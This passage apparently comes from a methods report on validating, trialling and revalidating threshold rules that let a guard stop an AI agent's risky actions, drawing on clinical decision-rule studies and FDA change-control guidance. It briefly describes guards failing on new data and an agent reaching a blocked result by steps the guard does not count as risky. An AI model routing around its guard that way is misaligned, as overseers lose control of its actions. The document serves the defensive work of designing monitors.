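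Sadhu and colleagues also built their own score from a model's internal activity. Its average AUC was 0.85 when they built it on the same kind of data, but 0.73 on datasets not used to build it. A single threshold for all domains worked far worse. When that threshold was meant to catch 95% of violations, the false-positive rate rose to between 77% and 94%.

### Repairing a rule that fails

A company whose rule fails on local data can reset the threshold, recalibrate the score or derive the rule again. Each option needs more data than the one before, so it makes sense to consider them in that order. The first two are often enough, since Van Calster and colleagues note that calibration usually worsens more than discrimination when a model is used in a new place.

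| Repair | What changes | Local data needed | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | One number | Acceptable actions for a false-positive target; harmful ones too for a sensitivity target | Poor ranking |
| Recalibrate the score | The probability attached to each score | Labelled actions of both kinds, spread over the range of scores | Poor ranking |
| Derive the rule again | The score and the threshold | A full derivation cohort and separate test cases | Bad labels, or harms missing from the cohort |

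To get a false-positive rate of 5%, the company collects acceptable local actions and resets the threshold so that the rule stops 5% of them. When Tehabsim and colleagues did this with real users' prompts, the detector's false-positive rate on other real users' prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. If harmful actions are very rare, the company can set the threshold using all local actions, without labelling them as acceptable or harmful. For example, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, a threshold that stops 5% of all actions must stop between 4.9% and 5.0% of the acceptable ones.

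A threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate using 200 independent acceptable actions will usually have a true rate between about 2.5% and 8.5%. With 1,000 actions, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.5%.

Validating the rule on a sample of acceptable actions can't show how many harmful actions it misses, because that depends on the scores of harmful actions. A rule that stops 5% of acceptable actions could stop every harmful one or none. Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms will either let more harmful actions through or leave the number unchanged.

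Counting how often the rule stops the agent doesn't solve the problem either. The share of all actions that the rule stops is

prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate

With a prevalence of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the rule stops 0.999% of actions if its sensitivity is zero and 1.099% if its sensitivity is 100%. The company would have to know the false-positive rate to within a tenth of a percentage point to distinguish these two cases by the share of actions stopped.

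Zhang and colleagues show that a repaired false-positive rate can be misleading. After they reset their thresholds on acceptable requests from the new benchmark, the false-positive rate was between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 combinations of model, layer and direction. They note that this was guaranteed, because they measured the rate on the same requests they used to set the thresholds. But average sensitivity was only 6.4% to 14.4%, compared with 5% for stopping 5% of requests at random. Even thresholds chosen using the correct answers reached only 6.9% to 14.8%.

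Zhang and colleagues call this ranking collapse and distinguish it from threshold shift, which a company can fix by moving the threshold. To tell the two apart, the company needs some labelled harmful cases of its own. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome group for an external validation. When harms are rare, that group is the harmful actions. To show a sensitivity of at least 99%, the rule must catch all of 299 harmful actions, as calculated earlier.

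**Recalibrating the score.** Resetting one threshold is enough when only one decision depends on the score. The charging-station agent from the first section has three thresholds, and a threshold derived from costs assumes that 0.85 really means 85%. In such cases it is better to correct the score itself. A common method fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to local labelled cases:

log-odds of the corrected probability = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the original probability

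The number *a* shifts all the scores up or down, and *b* makes them more or less extreme. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19. Across 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the pooled estimate of *b* was 0.50, so the model's predictions were much too extreme. With *a* set to 0, a predicted risk of 90% (odds of 9 to 1) would be corrected to 75% (odds of √9, or 3 to 1).

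If two settings differ only in how common harmful actions are, *b* is 1 and the company can calculate *a* without fitting anything. Suppose 10% of actions were harmful where the designers derived the score and 1% are harmful locally. The odds that an action is harmful fall by a factor of 11, so a confidence of 0.85 that an action is acceptable becomes about 0.98. A company that kept using the old scores with a cost-based threshold of 0.90 would stop this action unnecessarily. This calculation is wrong if the harmful actions also differ in kind, for example by being subtler.

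Recalibrating confidence scores on one dataset may not help on another. Weng and colleagues fitted a correction on one benchmark and reduced the calibration error of their single-prompt scores to 0.042 on test cases from that benchmark, but the error was 0.133 on a second benchmark. With a false-positive target of 5%, the corrected scores gave average false-positive rates of 17.4% and 19.5% on the second benchmark, no better than the uncorrected scores. Recalibrating on local data can correct the probabilities, but it does not improve how the scores rank cases.

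When a score no longer ranks actions well on new data, the company needs a new score. Zhang and colleagues' probes had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.67 when transferred to a new benchmark, while probes trained on that benchmark reached 0.80 to 0.98. Sadhu and colleagues' score also fell to about chance when they built it only on content-safety data and tested it on compliance data, or the reverse.

A score may lose its ability to rank cases because it never measured what its designers thought it did. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures from X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients matched on age, sex, symptoms and other characteristics, as well as on scanner type and X-ray priority, the AUC fell to 0.52. The model had apparently relied on signs of who was likely to have a fracture, including which scanner was used. A guard could similarly learn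 that deletions in one team's folders tend to be harmful, which would be useless at a company with other folders.

AUC can fall even when the score has not got worse, because cases that resemble each other are harder to tell apart. In a test of 104 models for heart disease, the median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of the drop disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients. If a guard's AUC falls at a company whose agent does only risky database work, a new guard trained there may not do much better.

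Each of these repairs creates a new rule, which needs its own test on cases not used in the repair. The second Epic model, for example, used new predictors and a new algorithm, and was then tested at four health systems.

Some companies can't label local cases because they have promised customers that no employee will read their data. Faulkner and colleagues designed their method for this situation. A model trained on public data estimates whether each of the guard's decisions is right, without anyone reading the input. Its scores ranked decisions usefully, but limiting the error rate to 15% meant keeping only 37.5% to 52.0% of the guard's decisions, even for the best models. That is too imprecise to verify a sensitivity of 95%, and the estimating model may also fail on unfamiliar data. Asking a few customers for permission to label some of their sessions would give better evidence, as long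 as those customers resemble the others.

### Whether any rule is ever "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues think researchers should stop calling models "validated". A single external validation shows how a model performed in one place, at one time, with one method of measurement, and all three can differ at the next hospital. They also object to journals that require an external validation in every paper presenting a new model, because researchers may then report a favourable result from a single setting. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* adds that readers may wrongly take the word as approval for clinical use, and that the word suggests a model has reached some standard, although researchers can "validate" a model and find that it performs badly.

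One objection is that this standard would rule out almost all practical knowledge. No number of tests can prove that a bridge design or a drug will work next time, but engineers and doctors reasonably rely on good records. Van Calster and colleagues accept much of this. They write that good results from tens of varied locations, with little difference between them, would be important and reassuring, although not a guarantee.

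The two positions are therefore closer than the title of their paper suggests, and arithmetic shows how the evidence builds up. Suppose a rule has been tested at *k* companies and its performance at the next one is equally likely to take any rank among the *k* + 1 results. The chance that the rule does worse there than at every earlier company is then 1/(*k* + 1), which is 50% after one test and 5% after 19. One good result is thus weak evidence about the worst performance a new user should expect, while 19 are fairly strong evidence.

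But the calculation fails if a vendor chose the test sites for convenience, or if the new company uses the agent for something the others didn't. It also doesn't measure how bad the worst result was. The COVID-19 model had a respectable pooled AUC of 0.77, but the 95% prediction interval for a new group of patients ran from 0.63 to 0.87. Deaths in a new group could range from about a quarter of the predicted number to nearly twice that number. The twenty-four tests showed that the model's probabilities were not safe to use without local checks.

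Even when a rule is called "validated", only one of its two error rates may be stable across new data. The Ottawa ankle rules missed few fractures overall, but their specificity varied so much that a hospital couldn't predict how many X-rays they would avoid. The AI studies in this section mostly measured the false-positive rate rather than the rate of misses, and they used public datasets rather than data from companies running agents. They are good evidence that a threshold can fail on new data, but they can't show how often agent rules fail in practice or how many harmful actions those rules would miss.

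A vendor could replace the word "validated" with the rule's version and threshold, where and when the test cases came from, how many were harmful, and the error rates at each site. A buyer could then judge how closely those sites resemble its own.

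## Impact studies: whether using the rule reduces harm

A rule can have very low error rates at every company that tests it and still prevent no harm. Only an impact study, which compares outcomes with and without the rule, can show what users do after the rule stops an agent and whether they would have prevented the harm without it.

### Why an accurate rule may not help

People may ignore an accurate rule. Stiell, Grimshaw and colleagues (2007), in *A matched-pair cluster design study protocol*, planned a trial of a rule for neck injuries after two large studies had shown that it was accurate. One of their reasons was that doctors who followed the ankle rules might not follow this one, because a broken neck is far more serious than a broken ankle. Even a perfect screening tool would also do little for patients who decline or put off what it recommends. Moes and colleagues note that up to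 half of the Parkinson's patients whose doctors consider an advanced treatment appropriate refuse the referral or put it off.

A rule also can't improve on people who already make good decisions. *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine* (Morgenstern, 2023) compares two places that introduced the PECARN rule, which helps doctors decide which children with head injuries need a CT scan. In one, the share of these children who were scanned fell from 21% to 15%. In the other, in Italy, it went from 7.3% to 8.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

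Doctors may apply a rule to the wrong patients. The PERC rule uses eight criteria to rule out a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, without tests. It is meant for patients whose risk the doctor already puts below 15%. *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) reports that pooled studies found clots in fewer than 1% of the patients the rule cleared. In two European studies that included patients at every level of risk, the figures were 5.4% and 6.7%.

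Finally, people may watch an agent less closely because the rule exists. Suppose an agent's users watch it closely and catch 60 of every 100 harmful actions in time. Their company then installs a guard that pauses 80 of every 100 harmful actions for the user's approval. The users stop watching and mistakenly approve a quarter of those 80. The guard and the users together now prevent 60 harmful actions, as many as the users caught before.

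### Three trials of accurate rules

Three medical trials tested rules that had already done well in validation. Two of the rules reduced testing and one didn't.

| | Canadian C-Spine Rule | Canadian CT Head Rule | PERC rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Neck injury | Head injury | Clot in the lung |
| Emergency departments | 12 in Canada | 12 in Canada | 14 in France |
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 | 1,916 |
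| Share scanned or X-rayed, with the rule | 61.7% before, 53.3% after | 62.8% before, 76.2% after | 13% |
| Share scanned or X-rayed, without the rule | 52.8% before, 58.9% after | 67.5% before, 74.1% after | 23% |
| Missed cases found later | None | None | 1 with the rule, none without |

**The neck rule.** Stiell, Clement and colleagues' *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (2009) paired hospitals with similar imaging rates and randomly picked one of each pair to adopt the rule. Doctors at those six hospitals agreed to follow it as policy and attended a one-hour teaching session. They also had to fill in a form before any neck imaging, either ticking the rule's criteria or giving a reason for overriding it. Doctors at the other six hospitals carried on as usual and didn't know they were in a study.

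Imaging fell by 8.4 percentage points where doctors used the rule and rose by 6.1 points elsewhere, a difference of 14.5 points. Part of this could be regression to the mean, because the hospitals that adopted the rule happened to start with higher rates. In the second year alone, the gap was only 5.6 points. However, the researchers then withdrew the teaching and the forms and collected data for another year, and the gap widened to 8.6 points, which regression to the mean alone would not explain.

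The researchers checked emergency department logs for patients who came back within 30 days, and the records of the neurosurgical centres that usually take such patients, and found no missed injuries. But only about 1,700 patients at the rule hospitals went without imaging that year, so by the rule of three the true share with a missed injury could be almost 0.2%. The rule flagged all 23 important injuries that year, which is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 85%. Adding the earlier studies gives stronger evidence of safety, with 380 injured patients in total and a sensitivity of 99.7%.

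Over the same period, the same group tested a rule for head CT scans, with the same kind of policy, teaching and compulsory form. The rule caught all 88 important brain injuries among the patients with usable forms. But scanning rose in both groups of hospitals. It rose more where doctors had the rule, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16).

The most likely explanation is that hospitals were already scanning about as few patients as the rule could achieve. The validation study had suggested that the head rule could reduce scanning to 62.4% of patients, and the hospitals that adopted it were already scanning 62.8%. The neck rule had room for a reduction of about six percentage points. Doctors also overrode the head rule more often. They ordered a scan against its advice in 141 cases, with 909 completed forms, compared with 40 cases and 1,672 forms for the neck rule. In interviews,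 many doctors said they could easily get around the form without consequences, and they commonly said that overcrowding led doctors to scan patients in the hope of discharging them sooner.

Morgenstern thinks the head rule may do harm. The trial is weak evidence for that, because scanning also rose without the rule and one of the six hospitals using the rule reached an unusually high 94%. It is better evidence that an accurate rule, a lecture and a form are sometimes not enough to reduce scanning. *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules* describes a second randomised trial, which combined reminders about the same rule with feedback on doctors' performance. Scanning went from 41.5% to 39.8% with this programme and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it, so this trial also showed no clear effect.

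**The lung rule.** In the French PROPER trial, each emergency department used PERC for six months and its usual methods for another six, in random order, with a two-month gap between. The usual methods began with a blood test, followed by a CT scan if the result was positive. The researchers followed patients for three months to look for missed clots. Under the protocol by Freund and colleagues, three experts would judge each possible case without knowing which strategy the patient had received.

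*Effect of the Pulmonary Embolism Rule-Out Criteria on Subsequent Thromboembolic Events* (2018) reports that doctors scanned 13% of patients when they used the rule and 23% when they didn't. Patients treated with the rule also spent about half an hour less in the emergency department. One patient in the group treated with the rule had a missed clot, compared with none in the other group. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase in missed clots of up to 1.5 percentage points. The upper end of the confidence interval for the difference was 0.8 points, which was within that limit.

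Two problems make this result less secure. Wiki Journal Club's *PROPER* notes that the researchers lost contact with 54 patients, and that the rule would have failed under worst-case assumptions about them. It also reports that 48% of patients met all eight PERC criteria in the rule periods, compared with 38% in the usual periods. Doctors knew which period they were in, so they may have enrolled healthier patients, or recorded findings more favourably, while the rule was in force.

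### Rules against unaided judgement

Morgenstern's main complaint is that researchers rarely compare rules with doctors' unaided judgment, and that the rules seldom do better when compared. He cites a survey of one emergency medicine journal in which 15 of 131 studies of decision aids made this comparison. ACEP Now's *Published clinical decision aids may lack validation* gives different counts for what appears to be the same survey, 21 of 171 aids, but the proportion is similar. Morgenstern reports that the aid outperformed doctors in only 10% of the comparisons and that doctors outperformed the aid in 29%.

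He also cites *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015), which found 31 studies with 46 comparisons between a rule and doctors' judgement of the same patients. "Cleared" below means classified as not having the disease.

| Result for the rule, compared with judgement | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Missed fewer cases, but cleared fewer patients | 2 |
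| Missed a similar share and cleared more patients | 9 |
| Missed a similar share and did not clear more | 27 |
| Missed more cases, but cleared more patients | 2 |
| Missed more cases and did not clear more | 6 |

As Morgenstern writes, no rule both missed fewer cases and cleared more patients. But in nine comparisons, the rule spared more people further tests with no measurable increase in missed cases, which is the purpose of many rules. That is about one comparison in five, so "seldom" is fair, but "never" would be too strong.

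Sanders and colleagues, however, attribute the differences between doctors' judgement and decision rules mostly to different thresholds. In one study of 8,138 patients with a possible clot in the lung, doctors who treated a risk under 15% as low had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 69%, while the PERC rule had 96% and 25%. The doctors could have caught more clots by using a lower threshold. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so these figures don't establish whether the doctors or PERC did better.

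In 33 of the 46 comparisons, doctors filled in a structured form when they gave their judgement. The form often covered the rule's own items, which may have made their judgement better than it is on an ordinary shift. Most of the studies also tested the rule as an alternative to the doctor's judgement, although doctors normally use a rule as an aid and can overrule it. In many studies, however, the researchers who calculated the rule's results might have known which patients had the disease, which would favour the rule.

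Randomised trials avoid some of these problems by comparing care with a rule to care without one. *Systematic review of the effects of care provided with and without diagnostic clinical prediction rules* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) found 27 such trials, covering 14 conditions. Rules reduced antibiotic prescriptions for sore throats by about 14% and let more patients with chest pain go home early. They made no clear difference to the number of burst appendixes or unnecessary appendix operations, and they didn't improve the care of feverish children. Few of the trials reported how patients fared, and most had a high or unclear risk of bias on at least three of six criteria.

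Rules may still be useful despite this criticism, but whoever proposes a threshold rule for an agent should show that it does better than the judgement it replaces or assists. That may be the judgement of a user who approves each command, or of an agent whose prompt simply tells it to ask if it is unsure.

### Designing an impact study for an agent

Applying these designs to agents is only a proposal. A company could begin by running the rule silently, with the guard scoring every action and recording which ones it would have stopped, but stopping none. The hypothetical rule from the first section, for example, would have stopped 80 of 100 harmful actions. If users caught 50 of those 80 themselves before any damage occurred, the rule could prevent harm from at most the other 30, assuming users stay as watchful as before. If that wouldn't justify its 999 needless stops, the company could drop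 the rule without a trial.

Running the rule silently can't show how people or agents respond when it stops an action. An agent that can't delete a folder may overwrite the files in it instead, and a user who is tired of questions may switch the guard off. To measure these responses, the company has to enforce the rule for a randomly chosen group of users and not for the rest.

Randomising single actions would be a mistake, because a user who has just seen the guard stop one deletion may treat the next one differently. Randomising users avoids this when each works alone. If colleagues share files, one person's agent can destroy another's work, so randomising teams or whole organisations is better. Organisations that helped test an early version of the guard make poor controls. Seven of the 12 hospitals in the neck trial had helped validate the rule, and Stiell and colleagues suspect that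 some doctors there were already following it.

Comparing the months before and after launch is cheaper but can mislead. At the hospitals that adopted the neck rule, this comparison would have shown a fall of 8.4 points rather than the 14.5-point difference from the other hospitals. For the head rule, it would have made the rule appear responsible for a 13-point rise in scanning, although scanning rose about half as much at hospitals without the rule. An agent's tasks and underlying model can change far more in a year than a hospital does. A crossover design like PROPER's helps if half the organisations start with the rule and half without it, so that a new model introduced midway affects both groups.

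The control group should use agents the way people do now. If users currently approve every command, comparing the rule with an unguarded agent would exaggerate the rule's benefit. When the rule replaces constant approvals, the trial must show that it saves attention without causing appreciably more harm, as PERC had to reduce scans without missing too many clots, whereas a rule added to an unchecked agent must be shown to reduce harm. A third group could get a simple alternative, such as a fixed list of commands that always require approval, to test whether the confidence score adds any benefit.

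The primary outcome is harm. As with a derivation cohort, reviewers should judge every session by the same standard without knowing its group. If a guard's questions make users inspect their files more often, those users will report more damage even if no more has occurred. The analysis should also include every user assigned to the rule, even those who switched it off, because switching it off is one of the rule's effects. The neck trial likewise kept patients in its analysis when their doctors had disregarded the rule.

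The trial should also count lost work, including tasks that the agent abandoned or finished late because of a stop. It should measure human attention by the minutes people spend on the agent's questions, not just by the number of questions. Such outcomes are easy to drop from a trial. Stiell and colleagues had planned to measure patients' satisfaction, length of stay and costs, but left out all three when their funder cut the budget.

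Precautions can also cause harm. Freund and colleagues cite an estimate that if doctors tested 10,000 patients whom PERC had cleared, they would find 30 clots they would otherwise have missed, but the testing and treatment would cause about 73 serious complications, 36 of them fatal. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 4 to 69 deaths, but a trial that counted only missed clots would leave these deaths out. For an agent, the equivalent might be a security update delayed by a day because the guard was waiting for an answer.

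Two of the agent studies described earlier measured part of a rule's impact. Feng and colleagues compared harm rates for phone agents with and without a guard, and Rahman and colleagues counted how many tasks an agent still completed under their rule. Both used benchmark tasks or recorded sessions, with no user who might carelessly approve stopped actions or turn the guard off.

### Why rare harms make trials large

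Suppose an agent does serious damage in one session in 1,000, and a company hopes that its rule will halve this. A standard formula gives the number of sessions each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]/(*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁, the rate of harm without the rule, is 0.001, and *p*₂, the rate with it, is 0.0005. The study needs about 47,000 sessions per group.

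| Sessions with harm, without the rule | Sessions needed per group to detect a halving |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.7 million |

The trial in each row needs about 70 harmful sessions in total, so it takes longer when harm is rarer. Halving the harm is also an optimistic target. If the rule prevented only a fifth of the harm, the trial in the middle row would need about 350,000 sessions per group.

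These figures are correct only if sessions are independent, but one user's sessions resemble each other. The earlier correction for clustered data multiplies the number of sessions needed by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of sessions per randomised unit and ρ is the correlation between them. With 50 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.98, and the trial in the middle row needs about 3,700 users in total. If the company randomises organisations with 1,000 sessions each, even a correlation of 0.005 gives a multiplier of about 6, and the trial needs more than 560 organisations. Most companies that use agents could not run a trial of that size, though a large vendor could.

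Showing that a rule causes no extra harm is just as demanding. In the PROPER trial of the PERC rule, Freund and colleagues expected doctors to miss a clot in 1.5% of patients under the usual methods and were willing to accept 3% with the rule. This required 1,624 patients, before allowing for clustering and patients lost to follow-up. Missed clots were much rarer than expected. If the true rate was around 0.1%, ruling out a doubling would have taken roughly 12,000 patients in each group. PROPER therefore showed that PERC adds few missed clots in absolute terms, but it couldn't show that the rule leaves the miss rate unchanged.

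### Surrogate outcomes

Researchers can run a smaller trial by measuring a surrogate outcome, which is more common than the harm and expected to track it. For an agent, this might be the number of risky commands that run, the number of files that users restore from backup, or the share of planted, harmless test actions that get past both the guard and the user. These events happen often enough for researchers to compare the trial's groups within weeks.

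A surrogate can improve while the harm doesn't. In PROPER, for example, doctors found clots at the first visit in 26 patients under the usual methods and in only 14 with PERC. By that measure PERC would have looked much worse, yet only one missed clot came to light in the following three months. As a possible explanation, Freund and colleagues point out that doctors diagnosed many more clots as scanning spread over the preceding 15 years, but the number of deaths from them didn't fall, so many of the extra clots were probably too small to matter.

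The number of actions that a guard blocks has the same weakness. A guard that blocks 500 risky deletions has prevented little harm if users had backups of 495 of the folders. An agent can also learn to reach the same result by steps that the guard doesn't count as risky, or users can teach it to. The number of risky commands then falls without anyone being protected.

A surrogate is more trustworthy if it is close to the harm and has risen and fallen with it in earlier trials. Counts of restored files are closer to the harm than counts of blocked commands, because a restoration means that something went wrong, but they don't measure leaked passwords. Planted test actions measure whether users are still attentive, but only if users can't tell them from real ones. A company should still record every serious harm in both groups, whichever surrogate it uses. One trial may have too few serious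 harms to compare, but several companies that define harm in the same way could pool their records.

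## Revalidation after models, tasks or behaviour change

An impact study of an agent rule can take months, and the company may replace the model behind the agent before the study ends. The measured error rates would then describe a system no longer in use. Revalidation means testing the rule again after a change, and the tests needed depend on what changed.

### Four changes that can invalidate a threshold

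Harmful actions can become more or less common, and the agent can get new tasks or users. Someone can change the model, the prompt or a tool. The rule itself can also change how users and agents behave.

| What changes | Calibration | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of harmful actions | All scores become too high, or all too low | Unchanged if the harms are of the same kinds | Unchanged |
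| Tasks or users | Can shift either way | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Model, prompt or tool | The same score may mean something else | Can rise or fall | Can rise or fall |
| Behaviour in response to the rule | Scores tend to become too high | Tends to fall | May also fall, which looks like an improvement |

Suppose harmful proposals from the hypothetical agent in the first section rise from 0.1% to 1% of all actions but are of the same kinds as before. The rule still stops 80% of them and 1% of the acceptable actions.

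| | Prevalence 0.1% | Prevalence 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions let through, per 100,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Share of stops that are right | 7% | 45% |
| Chance that an action scored 0.99 is acceptable | 99% | 91% |

The last row assumes that the scores were calibrated at the old prevalence. The odds that an action is harmful have since risen about tenfold. For an action scored 0.99, they were 1 to 99 and are now about 1 to 10. If the designer derived a threshold of 0.99 from a cost ratio of 100, the agent now takes some actions whose expected cost is nine times that of escalating. The right threshold on the old scale is 0.999. If the designer instead set the threshold from a tolerated miss rate, there is no reason to move it, because the miss rate is still 20%, but ten times as much harm gets through.

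A threshold may not transfer to new tasks or users, for the reasons given under external validation. It may also fail with a new model, even if the company keeps the old guard, because nobody has tested the guard on that model's actions. A new tool, such as access to email, adds kinds of harm that the derivation cohort doesn't contain.

### How medical models drift

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) studied seven models that predict kidney injury in hospital patients. The researchers built the models on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on each of the next nine years. The models ranked patients by risk about as well at the end as at the start, but they came to overstate the risk. The overstatement grew over time in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network.

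The main cause seems to have been a change in prevalence. Davis (2017) reports in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* that overprediction grew as kidney injuries and deaths became rarer. In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, where only the event rate changed, the ranking stayed the same and the predictions were neither too extreme nor too moderate, but the average prediction moved further from the actual rate at each step.

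A score that overstates danger leads to needless precautions. If harmful actions become more common, an agent's score will understate the danger instead.

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) tracked four AI systems for 18 to 24 months in one large healthcare organisation that left the models and their thresholds unchanged. Each cell in the table gives the values before deployment, in the first six months and after that. The calibration slope is *b* in the recalibration formula from the section on external validation. It should be 1, and a lower value means the predictions are too extreme.

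| System | AUC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital patients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk estimated from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

The AUC alone showed little wrong with the first three systems in the first six months. Calibration declined most when inputs were missing or late, such as a laboratory result that hadn't arrived when the model ran. Changes in patients' age and other demographics had a much weaker association with the decline. These are correlations from four systems, so they don't prove that missing or late inputs caused the decline.

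Still, missing inputs are a useful warning because staff can count them immediately, whereas the outcomes took between a day and eight weeks to reach the records. Similarly, a company can count, without labelling any actions, how often its guard receives a truncated session record or returns no score.

Medical drift is mostly gradual, but the kidney injury study still recommends not relying only on annual or twice-yearly updates and responding to periods of rapid drift. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that does this for COVID-19 patients in New York. After every 500 new patients, it checks calibration on the latest 2,000 and updates the model if the error exceeds a set limit.

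### How much of the model to update

Medical researchers usually try the smallest update first, as they do when a rule fails in a new setting. They adjust the intercept (*a* in the recalibration formula), then the intercept and slope (*b*) together, and only then refit the model by re-estimating the weight of each finding and perhaps adding new findings. Cowley and colleagues warn against discarding a rule that does badly on new patients and deriving another from an often much smaller set of cases, because this loses what the original data showed.

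A procedure called closed testing helps to choose between these options. In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* (Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues, 2017), the analyst refits the model on the new data and tests whether it fits significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, the analyst keeps the original. Otherwise the analyst compares the refitted model with one that has only a new intercept, then with one that has a new intercept and slope, and stops at the first simpler model that fits about as well. In the paper's example, a model for pregnancies that ultrasound couldn't locate, the procedure led to a full refit. The original model was based on only 197 women, while the two new datasets had 1,422 and 873, which was plenty for a refit.

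In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) used less data, an average of 456 patients and 60 deaths per quarter, to update a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. Mortality had fallen from 17.8% in the original data to 13.2%.

| Update | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score, quarterly updates | AUC, quarterly updates | Brier score, updates every two years | AUC, updates every two years |
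|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.114 | 0.601 |

Changing one number every quarter did better than changing fifteen, because 60 deaths are too few to estimate fifteen numbers well. Changing all fifteen did almost as well when each update used two years of data. However, these results overstate the benefit of frequent updating, because the study updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, while a hospital would have had to wait a year to learn which patients had survived.

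For an agent, adjusting the intercept suits a change in prevalence but not a new model, whose scores may have no stable relation to the old ones. *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, found no published methods for updating deep neural networks. But a company can run its stored, labelled actions through the new guard and set a new threshold the same day. It also needs labelled actions from the new agent, because the stored ones came from the old agent.

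### Agreeing on the tests in advance

Anyone who chooses the tests after an update will be tempted to pick ones the update passes. For medical AI, US regulators let manufacturers settle the tests beforehand in a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and the benefits and risks of each. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each one. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

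The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance gives the example of a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan states in advance how far the new model's sensitivity may fall below the original's. If false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within the margin, the manufacturer can release the new version and must tell users about it. Otherwise, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the new version. If the retrained model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer can't add that claim without a new application, because the plan contains no test for it.

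The guidance also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the version immediately before it. Without the comparison to the original, small losses can add up. If each update is allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity relative to its predecessor, a guard that starts at 95% can fall to 85% after five updates, even though every update passed.

A company could write a similar plan for an agent, listing the tests to run after a new model version, a reworded prompt or an added tool. The FDA recommends that a medical plan cover a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. An agent plan would be weaker because a company that rents its model from a vendor may not know what a new version changes. The company could also relax its own plan, whereas the FDA reviews a medical plan before anyone uses it.

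### When the rule hides its own errors

Using a rule changes the records that people later use to update it. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* discusses T-MACS, a model for patients who may be having a heart attack. The paper points out that putting such a model into practice can make it perform worse by changing which patients doctors see and how those patients' symptoms relate to their outcomes.

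For example, suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of deteriorating if untreated. Doctors treat everyone above 30%, and the treatment halves the risk, so only 20% of these patients deteriorate. If someone recalibrates the model on the records of these outcomes, it will give similar patients a risk of 20%. Doctors will then stop treating them, and 40% will deteriorate.

The same can happen with an agent. Suppose the guard stops a risky deletion, the user rewords the request, and the session ends with every file intact. A guard retrained on how sessions ended would learn that such deletions are safe. The labels should therefore describe what the proposed action would have done, not what happened after the guard stopped it.

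To keep such labels up to date, the company needs regular audits in which reviewers label random samples of both allowed and stopped actions, as they would for a derivation cohort. The sample of stopped actions shows how many stops were justified, and the sample of allowed actions shows how many harmful actions were missed. Both samples are needed to calculate the miss rate, because it depends on the total number of harmful actions.

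Detecting even a doubling of the miss rate takes many labels. Suppose the hypothetical rule's miss rate rises from 20% to 40%, so that 40 harmful actions get through per 100,000 instead of 20. If reviewers labeled about 45,000 allowed actions, they would find nine harmful ones on average at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If the company investigated whenever they found 15 or more, it would notice the doubling about 80% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time.

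| Miss rate before it doubles | Allowed actions to label, chosen at random | Known harmful cases to rerun instead |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45,000 | 35 |
| 5% | 180,000 | 170 |
| 1% | 900,000 | 900 |

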